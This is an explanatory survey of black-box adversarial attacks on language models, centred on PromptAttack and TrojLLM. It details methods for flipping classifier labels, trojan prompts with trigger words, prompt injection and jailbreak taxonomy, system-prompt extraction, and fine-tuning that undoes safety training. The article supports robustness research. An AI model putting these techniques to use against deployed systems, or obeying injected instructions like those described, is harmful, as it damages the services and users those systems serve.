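# Black-Box Attacks on Large Language Models: TrojLLM, PromptAttack and Other Methods That Need Only Query Access

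## Prompted language models and the kinds of attack on them

In a black-box attack on a language model, the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes. This is called query access. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can calculate from them how each change to an input would change the output. Most customers of a commercial language model have only query access.

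Researchers had already studied such attacks on text classifiers, which label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, for example, or sort news items by topic. In 2023, two methods extended this work to large language models. In PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) presented in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, the attacker asks the victim model (the model under attack) to rewrite an input so that the same model will misjudge it. TrojLLM, by Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023), automatically searches for a trigger word and a tampered prompt that force the model to give an answer the attacker has chosen. The models in these experiments, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, but *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still describes both classifiers and generative models as susceptible to adversarial prompts.

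### From text to a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from a user's text to a reply into tokenization (cutting the text into tokens), embedding (turning each token into a vector of numbers), computation in the layers of the network, and output. At the output step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are masked language models, which fill a blank anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing the text. They also output a probability for every token.

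When a company offers a model as a service, it keeps the weights on its own servers. The customer's program sends text to an interface on those servers (an API) and gets back text and, in some services, probabilities.

A model like this can act as a classifier without retraining. The technique is prompt-based learning, which Liu (2021) surveyed in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*: a template wraps the input in a text with an empty slot, the model fills the slot, and a rule converts the filler into an answer. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, use the review "No reason to watch it." They append "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. These are the label words, one for each class. If $T(x)$ is the review $x$ inside its template and $M(y)$ the label word for class $y$, the probability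 of the class is

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{blank} = M(y) \mid T(x)) = \frac{e^{s_{M(y)}}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

where $s_v$ is the score that the model computes for word $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "terrible" gets 0.12, "great" gets 0.03, and the other 0.85 is spread over words that nobody asked about. The classifier answers "negative". An attacker who wants the opposite answer has to push one of these two numbers past the other, and nothing else in the distribution matters.

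The choice of prompt has a large effect on the result. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences used throughout this literature, and got 92.7% accuracy with "great" and "terrible" as label words. Accuracy was 91.5% with "cat" and "dog", and 83.2% with "great" and "terrible" swapped. On a task with pairs of sentences, moving the blank from between the sentences to the end (and dropping the punctuation) lowered accuracy by more than 11 points. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to suit each prompt, so the model could learn to compensate for bad label words. A model with fixed weights can't do this, and swapped label words would mostly invert its answers.

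"It was" is a discrete prompt, made of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt replaces tokens with numerical vectors, which a developer tunes by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to reduce the model's error. Xue and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret soft prompts, that other models cannot use them, and that tuning them requires gradients, which an API does not supply. An attacker with query access therefore works mainly with discrete prompts. A prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples that show the model the task, such as a few reviews, each followed by its correct label word. GPT-3's users included up to 32 demonstrations chosen at random, while Gao and colleagues draw one from each class.

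### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Most of the experiments use two measures. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of unaltered inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. Papers differ in which inputs they count when calculating ASR. In the example below, which uses invented predictions, the attacker adds a trigger word to each of eight reviews to make the model answer "positive".

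| Review | True label | Prediction without trigger | Prediction with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive |
| 3 | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | negative | positive |
| 5 | negative | negative | positive |
| 6 | negative | negative | positive |
| 7 | negative | negative | negative |
| 8 | negative | positive | positive |

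Without the trigger the classifier is right on reviews 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so ACC is 6/8, or 75%.

Xu and colleagues count only inputs that the model first answered correctly, and ask how many of them it then gets wrong:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{inputs right before the attack}}$$

By this rule the attack in the table succeeds on two of six reviews (5 and 6), or 33%. (In their own experiments, a filter also replaces any rewritten input that strays too far from the original with the original, so such a rewrite counts as a failure.) Xue and colleagues count a triggered input as a success when the model gives it the target label. They give no formula for the rate and do not say whether it includes reviews that were positive to begin with. The table gives 7/8, or 88%, if those reviews are included, and 3/4, or 75%, if only the truly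 negative ones are.

So the same set of predictions yields 33%, 75% or 88%, and a TrojLLM figure in the nineties cannot be compared directly with a PromptAttack figure in the forties. The two attacks also have different aims, since PromptAttack succeeds with any wrong answer.

ASR also means little without ACC. In one comparison, Xue and colleagues fixed a rare word as the trigger and searched only for a prompt. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, they reached an ASR of 98.1% and an ACC of 47.3%. A prompt that gave every review the target label, with or without the trigger, would score 100% ASR and about 50% ACC on an evenly split test set. On AG's News, which has four topics, the same method had an ASR of 93.9% and an ACC of 26.1%, where guessing gives 25%. These results are poor evidence that the trigger had any effect.

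### Five kinds of attack on one film site

Suppose a film site puts every review into the "It was" prompt, sends it to a model and publishes the share of favourable reviews. The site also runs an assistant that answers visitors' questions from the stored reviews. Five kinds of attack could target this site, and people often confuse them. They differ in what the attacker changes, who can change it, and what the attacker wants.

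| Kind of attack | What changes | Who changes it | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input, slightly, with its meaning kept | Whoever submits that input | A wrong answer on that input |
| Universal trigger | Any input, always by the same added words | Anyone who knows the words | A chosen answer on many inputs |
| Trojan (backdoor) | Training data, weights or task prompt, before use | Someone who supplies part of the system | A chosen answer when the trigger is present, normal behaviour otherwise |
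| Prompt injection | Text reaching the model, which now contains instructions | A user, or the writer of a page or document that the model will process | Obedience to the attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreak | The request to the model | Usually the user | Output that the model's safety rules forbid |

A publicist could create an adversarial example by replacing adjectives in a hostile review with near-synonyms until the site counts it as favourable, even though human readers still see it as hostile. The publicist would have to repeat the process for each new review.

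A universal trigger saves that labour because the same string can be used on many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of tokens that would flip a sentiment classifier's prediction when placed before any review. They excluded sentiment words, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove nothing. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Finding the string required white-box access to a model, but using it does not, and Wallace and colleagues stress that anyone can pass such a string on. A trigger also doesn't have to look natural, whereas an adversarial example should.

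These triggers exploit a weakness that the classifier already had, whereas a Trojan is a weakness that an attacker has planted. The older way to plant one is through training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats backdoors as a special case of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or feedback that a model learns from. Xue and colleagues argue that a deployed prompt offers another route, because once a developer has fixed it for a task, it acts much like an extension of the weights. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a poisoned prompt to a prompt-sharing website and the film site's developer downloads it. The prompt passes every test on ordinary reviews, which is the difficulty with Trojans in general, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes.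 The attacker must then get the trigger word into the reviews they want to target.

Under all three of these attacks the model still classifies reviews, but badly, whereas prompt injection changes the task. A review might contain a sentence telling the assistant to recommend this film to every visitor, and the assistant might follow that instruction instead of summarising it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside stored content and the visitor who triggers it has typed nothing wrong. If the assistant can also send emails or edit files, the damage can go well beyond a bad recommendation.

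A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. If the assistant's maker has trained it to refuse certain requests, a visitor can try to jailbreak it by wording a request to get past the refusal. The site's classifier cannot be jailbroken because it can only return one of two labels.

Researchers use these terms in overlapping ways. Liao and colleagues group jailbreaks and prompt injection together as adversarial prompt attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal, and Xu and colleagues describe jailbreaks mainly as a way of extracting private training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, according to the OECD. These criteria are close to the columns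 of the table above and are more dependable than the names.

### Origins in images and text classifiers

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. With white-box access, the attacker can use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. This is harder to do with text because words are discrete, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK*. No word is one per cent of the way from "great" to "terrible", so an attacker has to replace whole words or characters, and readers can see every replacement.

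TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, does this with query access alone. The attacker sees the predicted label and its confidence score. The method first finds out which words the classifier leans on, by deleting them one at a time. If $F_Y(X)$ is the classifier's score for the label $Y$ on the sentence $X$, the importance of the word $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w)$$

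with an extra term when the deletion already flips the label. Then, starting with the most important word, TextFooler gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and drops any that would move the sentence too far from its original meaning, as a separate language model measures it. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack is over. If none does, the method keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

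On short film reviews, this cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about 17% of the words and using an average of 166 queries per review. Jin and colleagues report their main results as accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate. By Xu and colleagues' rule, the same result would be an ASR of about 87%, assuming the reviews the classifier originally got wrong stayed wrong. Longer texts took more queries, about 4,400 each for news articles averaging 885 words.

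BERT-ATTACK keeps the two stages but gets its replacement words from a second copy of BERT, which, unlike a list of synonyms, takes context into account. Li and colleagues leave the original word in place while BERT generates candidates, because if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. On long film reviews from IMDB, the method reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler.

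The weak point of this line of work is that the altered texts may not keep their meaning. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues had to use a dictionary to filter out antonyms in the sentiment tasks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for a later method, but also reports that some of the candidate replacements are not synonyms of the original word. If a replacement turns a lukewarm review into a good one, a classifier that changes its answer is correct, but the result still counts as a successful attack.

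## What query access lets an attacker see and do

TextFooler picks each replacement word using the classifier's confidence score. Many services don't return a score, so the attacker has to search in some other way or make many more queries. What an attacker can do depends on what the interface returns and what else the attacker has.

### Access as a function

Query access to a model is the ability to evaluate a function $f$ without opening it. Let $M_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$. Let $s$ be the text that the developer puts around every input, such as a template or a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application adds to each request). Let $r$ be the rule that determines which part of the model's output leaves the server. Then

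$$f(x) = r\big(M_\theta(s, x)\big)$$

The attacker sends an input $x_1$, receives $f(x_1)$, and uses the answer to choose $x_2$, and can continue this way up to a query budget of $B$. The attacker never sees $\theta$, the gradients or the internal states, and often does not see $s$. If the service samples its replies, $f(x)$ is a random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs.

For a classifier, $r$ is usually the probability of every class, only the most probable class, or free text that the attacker has to interpret. An application can reveal even less. The film site publishes only the share of favourable reviews, so on a page with 200 reviews, a publicist who gets the classifier to change one review's label to favourable sees only that the figure rises by half a percentage point.

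### Probabilities, labels and text

Suppose the publicist wants the site to count a hostile review as favourable, and replaces its words one at a time. The probabilities below are invented, and the only classes are "positive" and "negative".

| Version of the review | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull, clumsy and tiresome film | 0.10 | 0.90 | negative |
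| A slow, clumsy and tiresome film | 0.30 | 0.70 | negative |
| A slow, ungainly and tiresome film | 0.45 | 0.55 | negative |

A publicist makes two replacements in a text, one after the other, and the classifier labels all three versions "negative." If the publicist can see the probabilities, they can tell that both replacements helped and that one more will probably be enough to change the label, but the labels alone would have been the same if the replacements had made things worse.

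An attacker who sees only labels can need far more queries than one who sees probabilities. Suppose each of the three adjectives has 50 possible replacements. With probabilities, the publicist can try 50 words in the first position, keep the best, and do the same for the other two, using 150 queries in all. This works if the effects of the words roughly add up, so that a good choice in one position stays good when the others change. With labels alone, the publicist may have to try all 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations if only one flips the answer. Researchers have developed better searches for this "hard-label" setting, and *RL-ATTACK* cites several, including LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

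Some interfaces that return only a label still let an attacker estimate the probabilities. If the service samples its answer, the publicist can send each version 100 times and count the labels. The three versions would come back "positive" about 10, 30 and 45 times, with a standard error of at most five. The publicist can therefore see progress, but needs 100 times as many queries.

A setting called logit bias offers a cheaper way. It adds a number to one token's score before the model chooses. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a user can search for the smallest bias $\beta$ that makes the model choose a token it would otherwise have passed over. For the film classifier,

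$$\beta = \ln \frac{p(\text{negative})}{p(\text{positive})}$$

which is 2.20, 0.85 and 0.20 for the three versions. Each query halves the range in which $\beta$ can lie, so ten queries narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01. A model that returns nothing but its preferred label can therefore reveal its probabilities almost exactly, provided that the interface accepts a bias and the model always picks the highest-scoring token. A definition of feedback has to cover the controls on the input side as well as the fields in the reply.

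Free text is harder to use as a score than a probability. The attacker has to use a rule or another model to judge whether a reply is closer to the goal than the last one, or ask the victim model which of two inputs it would rate higher. But text can contain things a probability can't, including explanations, confidential instructions from the system prompt and, in PromptAttack, the adversarial example itself.

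### What the main interfaces return in 2026

The large providers have moved towards returning only text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return log-probabilities. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction on reasoning models began with o1-preview.

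Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias, and always leaves the log-probability field in the reply empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, so their answers remain random draws, and an attacker can still estimate how likely each answer is by counting how often it repeats.

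Google expanded and then restricted access to token probabilities within about a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced that the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives, and suggested using them for classification. Users later found that newer models refused such requests. The forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports an error on two preview models that had returned log-probabilities until that day. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on the same developer forum, described the change as intended for all 3.X models. Google has also removed some sampling controls. *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a guide to model settings on Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists temperature among the parameters that the latest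 general-use Gemini models no longer support.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, link the restrictions on log-probabilities and logit bias to attacks that had used them to recover parts of production models. The providers' pages do not give this reason. Reasoning also makes such probabilities less useful for classification. If $z$ is the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, the probability of a label is

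$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

and a single reply could show only the last factor, for one $z$. A model that has just argued itself into "negative" may give that word a probability of 0.99, even if half of its other lines of reasoning would have ended in "positive".

Withholding probabilities prevents only some attacks. Zhou and colleagues list 25 classes of attack on model services and assign 14 to a user who can only send queries. Of these, two need log-probabilities, eleven need only text, and one combines text with gradients from another model. Attacks that depend on probabilities can still target any application that publishes its own confidence scores.

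### Resources besides the interface

The feedback an attacker gets affects how many queries an attack needs, and therefore how much money and time it takes. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At 200 tokens in and 300 out, including reasoning, a query costs 1.7 cents. The 150-query search above would cost about $2.55 and the 125,000-query search about $2,100. The lowest of the three usage tiers on the page allows a million tokens a minute, so the longer search would take about an hour. A determined attacker could afford this, although the provider may notice 125,000 nearly identical reviews before the search finishes. Some researchers deliberately set expense aside. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) assumes large computational resources because it examines whether attackers can break a defence at all, rather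 than how hard that is.

Labelled examples matter most for an attack that has to work on many inputs. The publicist needs only one review to flip that review's classification, but an attacker looking for a universal trigger must test each candidate on a set of reviews with known labels. Testing just 1,000 candidates on 32 reviews takes 32,000 queries.

System prompts are usually secret, but an attacker may be able to recover them. Zhou and colleagues cite work that reliably extracted system prompts with simple text queries, including from commercial products, and a method that reconstructed a prompt from next-token probabilities alone. They also describe LLMmap, a tool that identified which of 42 model versions an application used, with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions. An attacker who knows both the prompt and the model can open an account with the provider, rebuild the film site's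 classifier there, and run every test query where the site can't see it.

An attacker who can't identify the model, or can't afford the queries, can instead develop attacks on a surrogate model whose internals they can fully access. The surrogate's usefulness depends on how often those attacks also work on the victim model.

The attacker may also be able to place text where others will use it, as in indirect prompt injection, and may never see the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues call this attacker a content injector and distinguish the role from that of a query-only user. They don't rank the two roles by strength, and one person may hold both.

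### Where authors draw the line

Papers define "black-box" differently, so the same attack can fall into different categories. TextFooler, for example, reads class probabilities but uses no gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* would call it black-box, and has a separate black-box category for attackers who see only generated text or a bare label. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) describes attacks that search using a probability distribution as grey-box, a term for anything between black-box and white-box. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, limits black-box access to requests and responses and lists raw token scores among what white-box models may expose.

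Under the definition of $f$ above, an interface that returns token probabilities gives query access with rich feedback, because the attacker sees more of the function's output but has no direct access to its internals. One objection to calling this access "black-box" is that probabilities carry far more information than text, enough for the attacks on production models that Zhou and colleagues cite. That is a good reason to report the type of feedback alongside the label, since a success rate obtained with probabilities is weak evidence about a service that returns only text.

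*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) distinguishes grey-box from black-box attackers by what they know in advance. Both have the same interface, but the grey-box attacker also knows how the developer fine-tuned the model, how many examples the developer used, and what similar data look like. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to one component, such as the part of a model that processes images. *A Systematic Survey on Black-Box Attacks in Large Language Models* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines black-box attacks as those that use inputs and outputs without internal knowledge, and sorts them by technique, such as manipulating context or generating attacks through automated search.

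A service that offers fine-tuning gives customers more than query access, even though the weights stay hidden, because they can change $\theta$ with their own data instead of only evaluating $f$. Zhou and colleagues therefore put such customers in a separate class. They cite an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Not every current model can be fine-tuned this way, and OpenAI does not support it for GPT-6 Astra.

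An attacker who prepares an attack on an open surrogate model has white-box access to the surrogate but little or no access to the victim. Jain and colleagues classify such attacks as black-box, along with attacks that query the victim. Of the 65 studies they count on models that handle images, sound or video as well as text, 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box, 4 are grey-box and 9 are mixed. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* uses "black-box" only for attackers who take no information from the victim. Papers in this area should therefore state how many queries the attacker sends to the victim, since an attack labelled black-box may send none or hundreds of thousands.

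A TrojLLM attacker needs different powers at different stages. During the search, the attacker uses their own account and controls both $s$ and $x$, so query access is enough to test candidate prompts on sample reviews. The attack then requires the film site's developer to adopt the poisoned prompt and the trigger to appear in a review, and queries can't bring about either. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that persistent backdoors often require grey-box or white-box access. A poisoned prompt avoids this requirement because its backdoor is in $s$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. It also fits poorly into the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, whose supply-chain attacker controls training data, model files or the software that loads them, but not task prompts from a sharing website.

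### A "query-agnostic" attack on retrieval

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on retrieval systems, which pick out the stored documents most relevant to a search. The attack aims to stop the retriever from finding a particular document. The paper calls it query-agnostic because the attacker doesn't know what ordinary users will search for after the attack. The attacker also can't send queries to the retriever, and doesn't know its architecture or the other documents in its collection. The attacker can only read a public document, such as a wiki page, and add a limited number of tokens to it.

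A retriever turns each text into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to that of the search. The attacker wants an edited document $d'$ that scores low, but knows neither the retriever nor the search. Li and colleagues replace the retriever with a surrogate $g$, and the search with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible searches that a language model writes from the document. They then look for

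$$\min_{d'} \max_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \text{sim}\big(g(d'), g(S)\big)$$

that is, for added tokens that keep the document far from even the closest search. The method alternates between two steps. It changes the added tokens to lower the highest similarity, then changes the searches to raise their similarity to the document again, so that the tokens must hold up against harder and harder searches. Both steps use gradients from the surrogate.

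Li and colleagues expect the result to transfer because retrievers tend to group texts by topic. They had a language model write 240 texts on 24 topics and measured how closely each topic's texts grouped together in a retriever built on the open model Qwen1.5-7B. Any two texts on chemical engineering were more similar to each other, by at least 0.1, than any chemical engineering text was to 99.6% of the texts on other topics. For film comedies the figure was 72.6%, falling to zero with a margin of 0.3. Under their theorem, if the added tokens push a document out of its group in the surrogate, a retriever with similarly tight groups will probably also place it outside.

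The argument is weak where it treats a document that the surrogate has misplaced as one whose topic has changed. A few added tokens need not change what a page is about, and a flawless retriever would leave the page where it was. Transfer therefore depends on different retrievers making similar mistakes, which only experiments can establish. Li and colleagues report that the same added tokens worked against several retrievers on standard test collections.

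## PromptAttack: asking a model to write inputs that mislead it

TextFooler needs a confidence score for each query, a supply of near-synonyms, and a separate model to check that the meaning is preserved. PromptAttack replaces most of these with the victim model itself. The attacker sends the model a sentence with its correct label and asks for a slightly altered sentence that means the same but would receive a different label. The attacker then asks the same model to classify the new sentence. Both steps need only the model's text output, so the method works on interfaces that provide no probabilities.

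### Two methods with the same name

A year earlier, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PromptAttack*, had used the name for a white-box method. Their attacker leaves the review alone and corrupts the template around it. The template places five tokens between the review and the blank, and the attacker looks for the five that make the classifier least accurate. For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, with input vector $e_w$, Shi and colleagues estimate the effect on the probability of the true label $y$ as

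$$a(w) = e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

The gradient gives the direction in which moving the vector at that position would make the true label more likely, so a low $a(w)$ marks a harmful token. The 100 lowest-scoring tokens become candidates. One version of the search swaps candidates into random positions. Another uses beam search, filling the positions from left to right and keeping the best few partial templates at each step. A third uses GPT-2, an early text generator, to write the tokens so that the template reads more naturally.

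On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, a template tuned for accuracy scored 89.79%, and the beam-search template scored 33.02%. The test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would score about 50%. The beam-search template scored below that because it partly reverses the classifier's answers. The random version scored 42.43%, but Shi and colleagues chose its final template by its accuracy on the test set, which makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is.

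This method needs gradients, so query access is not enough. Xu and colleagues' black-box PromptAttack changes the review and leaves the template unchanged.

### The request and its three parts

Xu and colleagues build each request from three parts. The original input contains the sentence and its correct label. The objective is to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning of the old one but that a classifier should label differently. The guidance specifies one kind of edit and includes an instruction to return only the new sentence. If the task involves a pair of sentences, the request also states which one to change.

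In the paper's main example, a reviewer complains that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and the audience can leave the theatre. The correct label is "negative", so Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a version that a classifier should call "positive", allowing up to two extra characters at the end. GPT-3.5 added a smiley, ":)". When they asked GPT-3.5 to judge the tone of each version, it labelled the original "negative" and the one with the smiley "positive".

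The attack calls the same weights $\theta$ twice, with different text around the input:

$$\tilde{x} = M_\theta(s_{\text{attack}}, x, y) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = M_\theta(s_{\text{task}}, \tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $y$ its correct label, $\tilde{x}$ the rewritten sentence and $\hat{y}$ the model's label for $\tilde{x}$. The attack succeeds if $\hat{y} \neq y$. The publicist from the earlier example could not make the first call through the film site, because the site puts every text into its own template. They would need either to know which model the site uses and open an account with its provider, or to have another model write the sentences.

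The request contains no information about the model's weaknesses or about earlier attempts that failed, so it is unclear how much it helps to have the model "fool itself". A short program could misspell words or add random characters without a language model. In Xu and colleagues' transfer tests, sentences written by GPT-3.5 misled both Llama 2 models more often than the sentences those models had written to mislead themselves.

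### Nine kinds of edit

The guidance can specify any of nine edits, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. In the table, GPT-3.5 generated the smiley, and the other examples are invented.

| Code | Edit requested | Example for the review above |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Misspell up to two words | "excitement" becomes "excitment" |
| C2 | Change up to two letters | "roll" becomes "rall" |
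| C3 | Add up to two characters at the end | ":)" |
| W1 | Replace up to two words with synonyms | "excitement" becomes "thrill" |
| W2 | Delete up to two words that add no meaning | "finally" disappears |
| W3 | Add up to two neutral words | "credits" becomes "end credits" |
| S1 | Add a short meaningless handle | "@qplm7" |
| S2 | Paraphrase the sentence | "Nothing thrills you until the film ends and you can go" |
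| S3 | Change the syntax | "Only when the credits roll does any excitement come" |

Several of these edits come from older attacks. For example, W1 follows TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, and S1 follows CheckList, a set of behavioural tests for language software. PromptAttack lets the model choose which words to edit, whereas TextFooler first tests which words the classifier relies on. Skipping this test saves many queries, but the model may edit a word that has no influence on the label.

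Xu and colleagues improve the attack in two ways. The few-shot variant includes five examples of the requested edit, each with an original sentence, an arrow and an edited version. The ensemble variant requests all nine edits and, from the results that mislead the model, keeps the one most similar to the original. If none mislead it, the attack fails and returns the original sentence.

An ensemble attack on one sentence therefore takes up to 19 queries: nine to generate the candidates, up to nine to check them, and one to confirm that the model classifies the original correctly. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries on short film reviews. The attacker can measure similarity without querying the victim, so they could also check the candidates most similar to the original first and stop at the first success.

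Xu and colleagues estimate that PromptAttack takes two seconds per input, compared with 50 seconds for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++, two existing collections of adversarial examples. Building those collections also took 16 and 105 gigabytes of graphics memory, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair to the collections, because each only has to be built once and anyone can then reuse its sentences on any model.

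### The fidelity filter

A model may ignore the instruction to preserve the meaning, so each rewrite has to pass a filter. If $h_{\text{word}}$ is the share of words changed and $h_{\text{bert}}$ a measure of similarity called BERTScore, the filter returns

$$g(x, \tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} \tilde{x} & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x,\tilde{x}) \le \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{bert}}(x,\tilde{x}) \ge \tau_2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

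A rejected rewrite therefore counts as a failed attack.

The first threshold, $\tau_1$, is 15% for character and word edits. Sentence edits have no such limit, since a paraphrase may change every word. The second threshold, $\tau_2$, is the average BERTScore of the AdvGLUE examples for the same task. It ranges from 0.924 to 0.938 and is 0.933 for SST-2.

BERTScore compares two sentences word by word. RoBERTa-large turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. Let $v_1, \dots, v_l$ be the vectors of the original sentence and $\tilde{v}_1, \dots, \tilde{v}_{\tilde{l}}$ those of the rewrite. Then

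$$p = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_j v_i^{\top}\tilde{v}_j \qquad q = \frac{1}{\tilde{l}}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde{l}} \max_i v_i^{\top}\tilde{v}_j \qquad h_{\text{bert}} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

$p$ is the average similarity between each word of the original and its closest counterpart in the rewrite. $q$ is the average similarity between each word of the rewrite and its closest counterpart in the original. The final score is the harmonic mean of $p$ and $q$, and identical sentences score 1.

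The review about the credits has 16 words. If the smiley counts as one added word, about 6% of the words have changed, well under the limit. Suppose the 16 original words keep their vectors and the smiley's best match has a similarity of 0.5, an invented figure. Then $p = 1$, $q = 16.5/17 = 0.971$, and the BERTScore is 0.985. The rewrite passes both tests, and since GPT-3.5 classified it as "positive", the attack has succeeded.

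Short sentences are harder to attack under these rules. Changing two words in a 13-word sentence alters 15.4% of its words, which is over the limit, so a word edit that uses both of its allowed changes fails automatically.

### Results on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues tested the method on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They used SST-2 and four tasks that involve pairs of sentences: judging whether two questions mean the same (QQP), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI). MNLI has two versions, so there were six test sets. The target models were the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers averaged each result over four styles of task description because wording affects how often an attack works.

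The baselines were AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, and AdvGLUE++ from 2023. AdvGLUE contains GLUE sentences altered by several older attacks on BERT-type models. The attacks behind AdvGLUE++ targeted three open chat models (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna) and changed only characters and words. Neither dataset adapts to the model under test, so both measure how well old attacks transfer to a new model. The table gives the average ASR in per cent over the six test sets.

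| Attack | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 37.58 | 40.76 | 25.51 | 25.51 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 9.77 | 10.36 | 6.64 | 39.23 |
| PromptAttack, ensemble | 50.82 | 63.20 | 42.54 | 59.90 |
| PromptAttack, few-shot ensemble | 40.08 | 61.80 | 48.34 | 59.15 |

On GPT-3.5, the few-shot ensemble did best on SST-2, at 75.23%, and worst on RTE, at 36.12%. Its average was almost twice that of AdvGLUE.

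The comparison with AdvGLUE++ depends heavily on the filter. Xu and colleagues applied only the 15% word limit to AdvGLUE++, which reduced its ASR on GPT-3.5 from 39.23% to 6.64%. PromptAttack's few-shot ensemble lost only 11 percentage points when its own filter was applied, partly because its sentence edits are exempt from the word limit. The ensemble's ASR is seven times that of AdvGLUE++ with the filters but only 1.5 times without them, and on RTE the unfiltered AdvGLUE++ has the higher ASR, at 51.78% to 43.39%.

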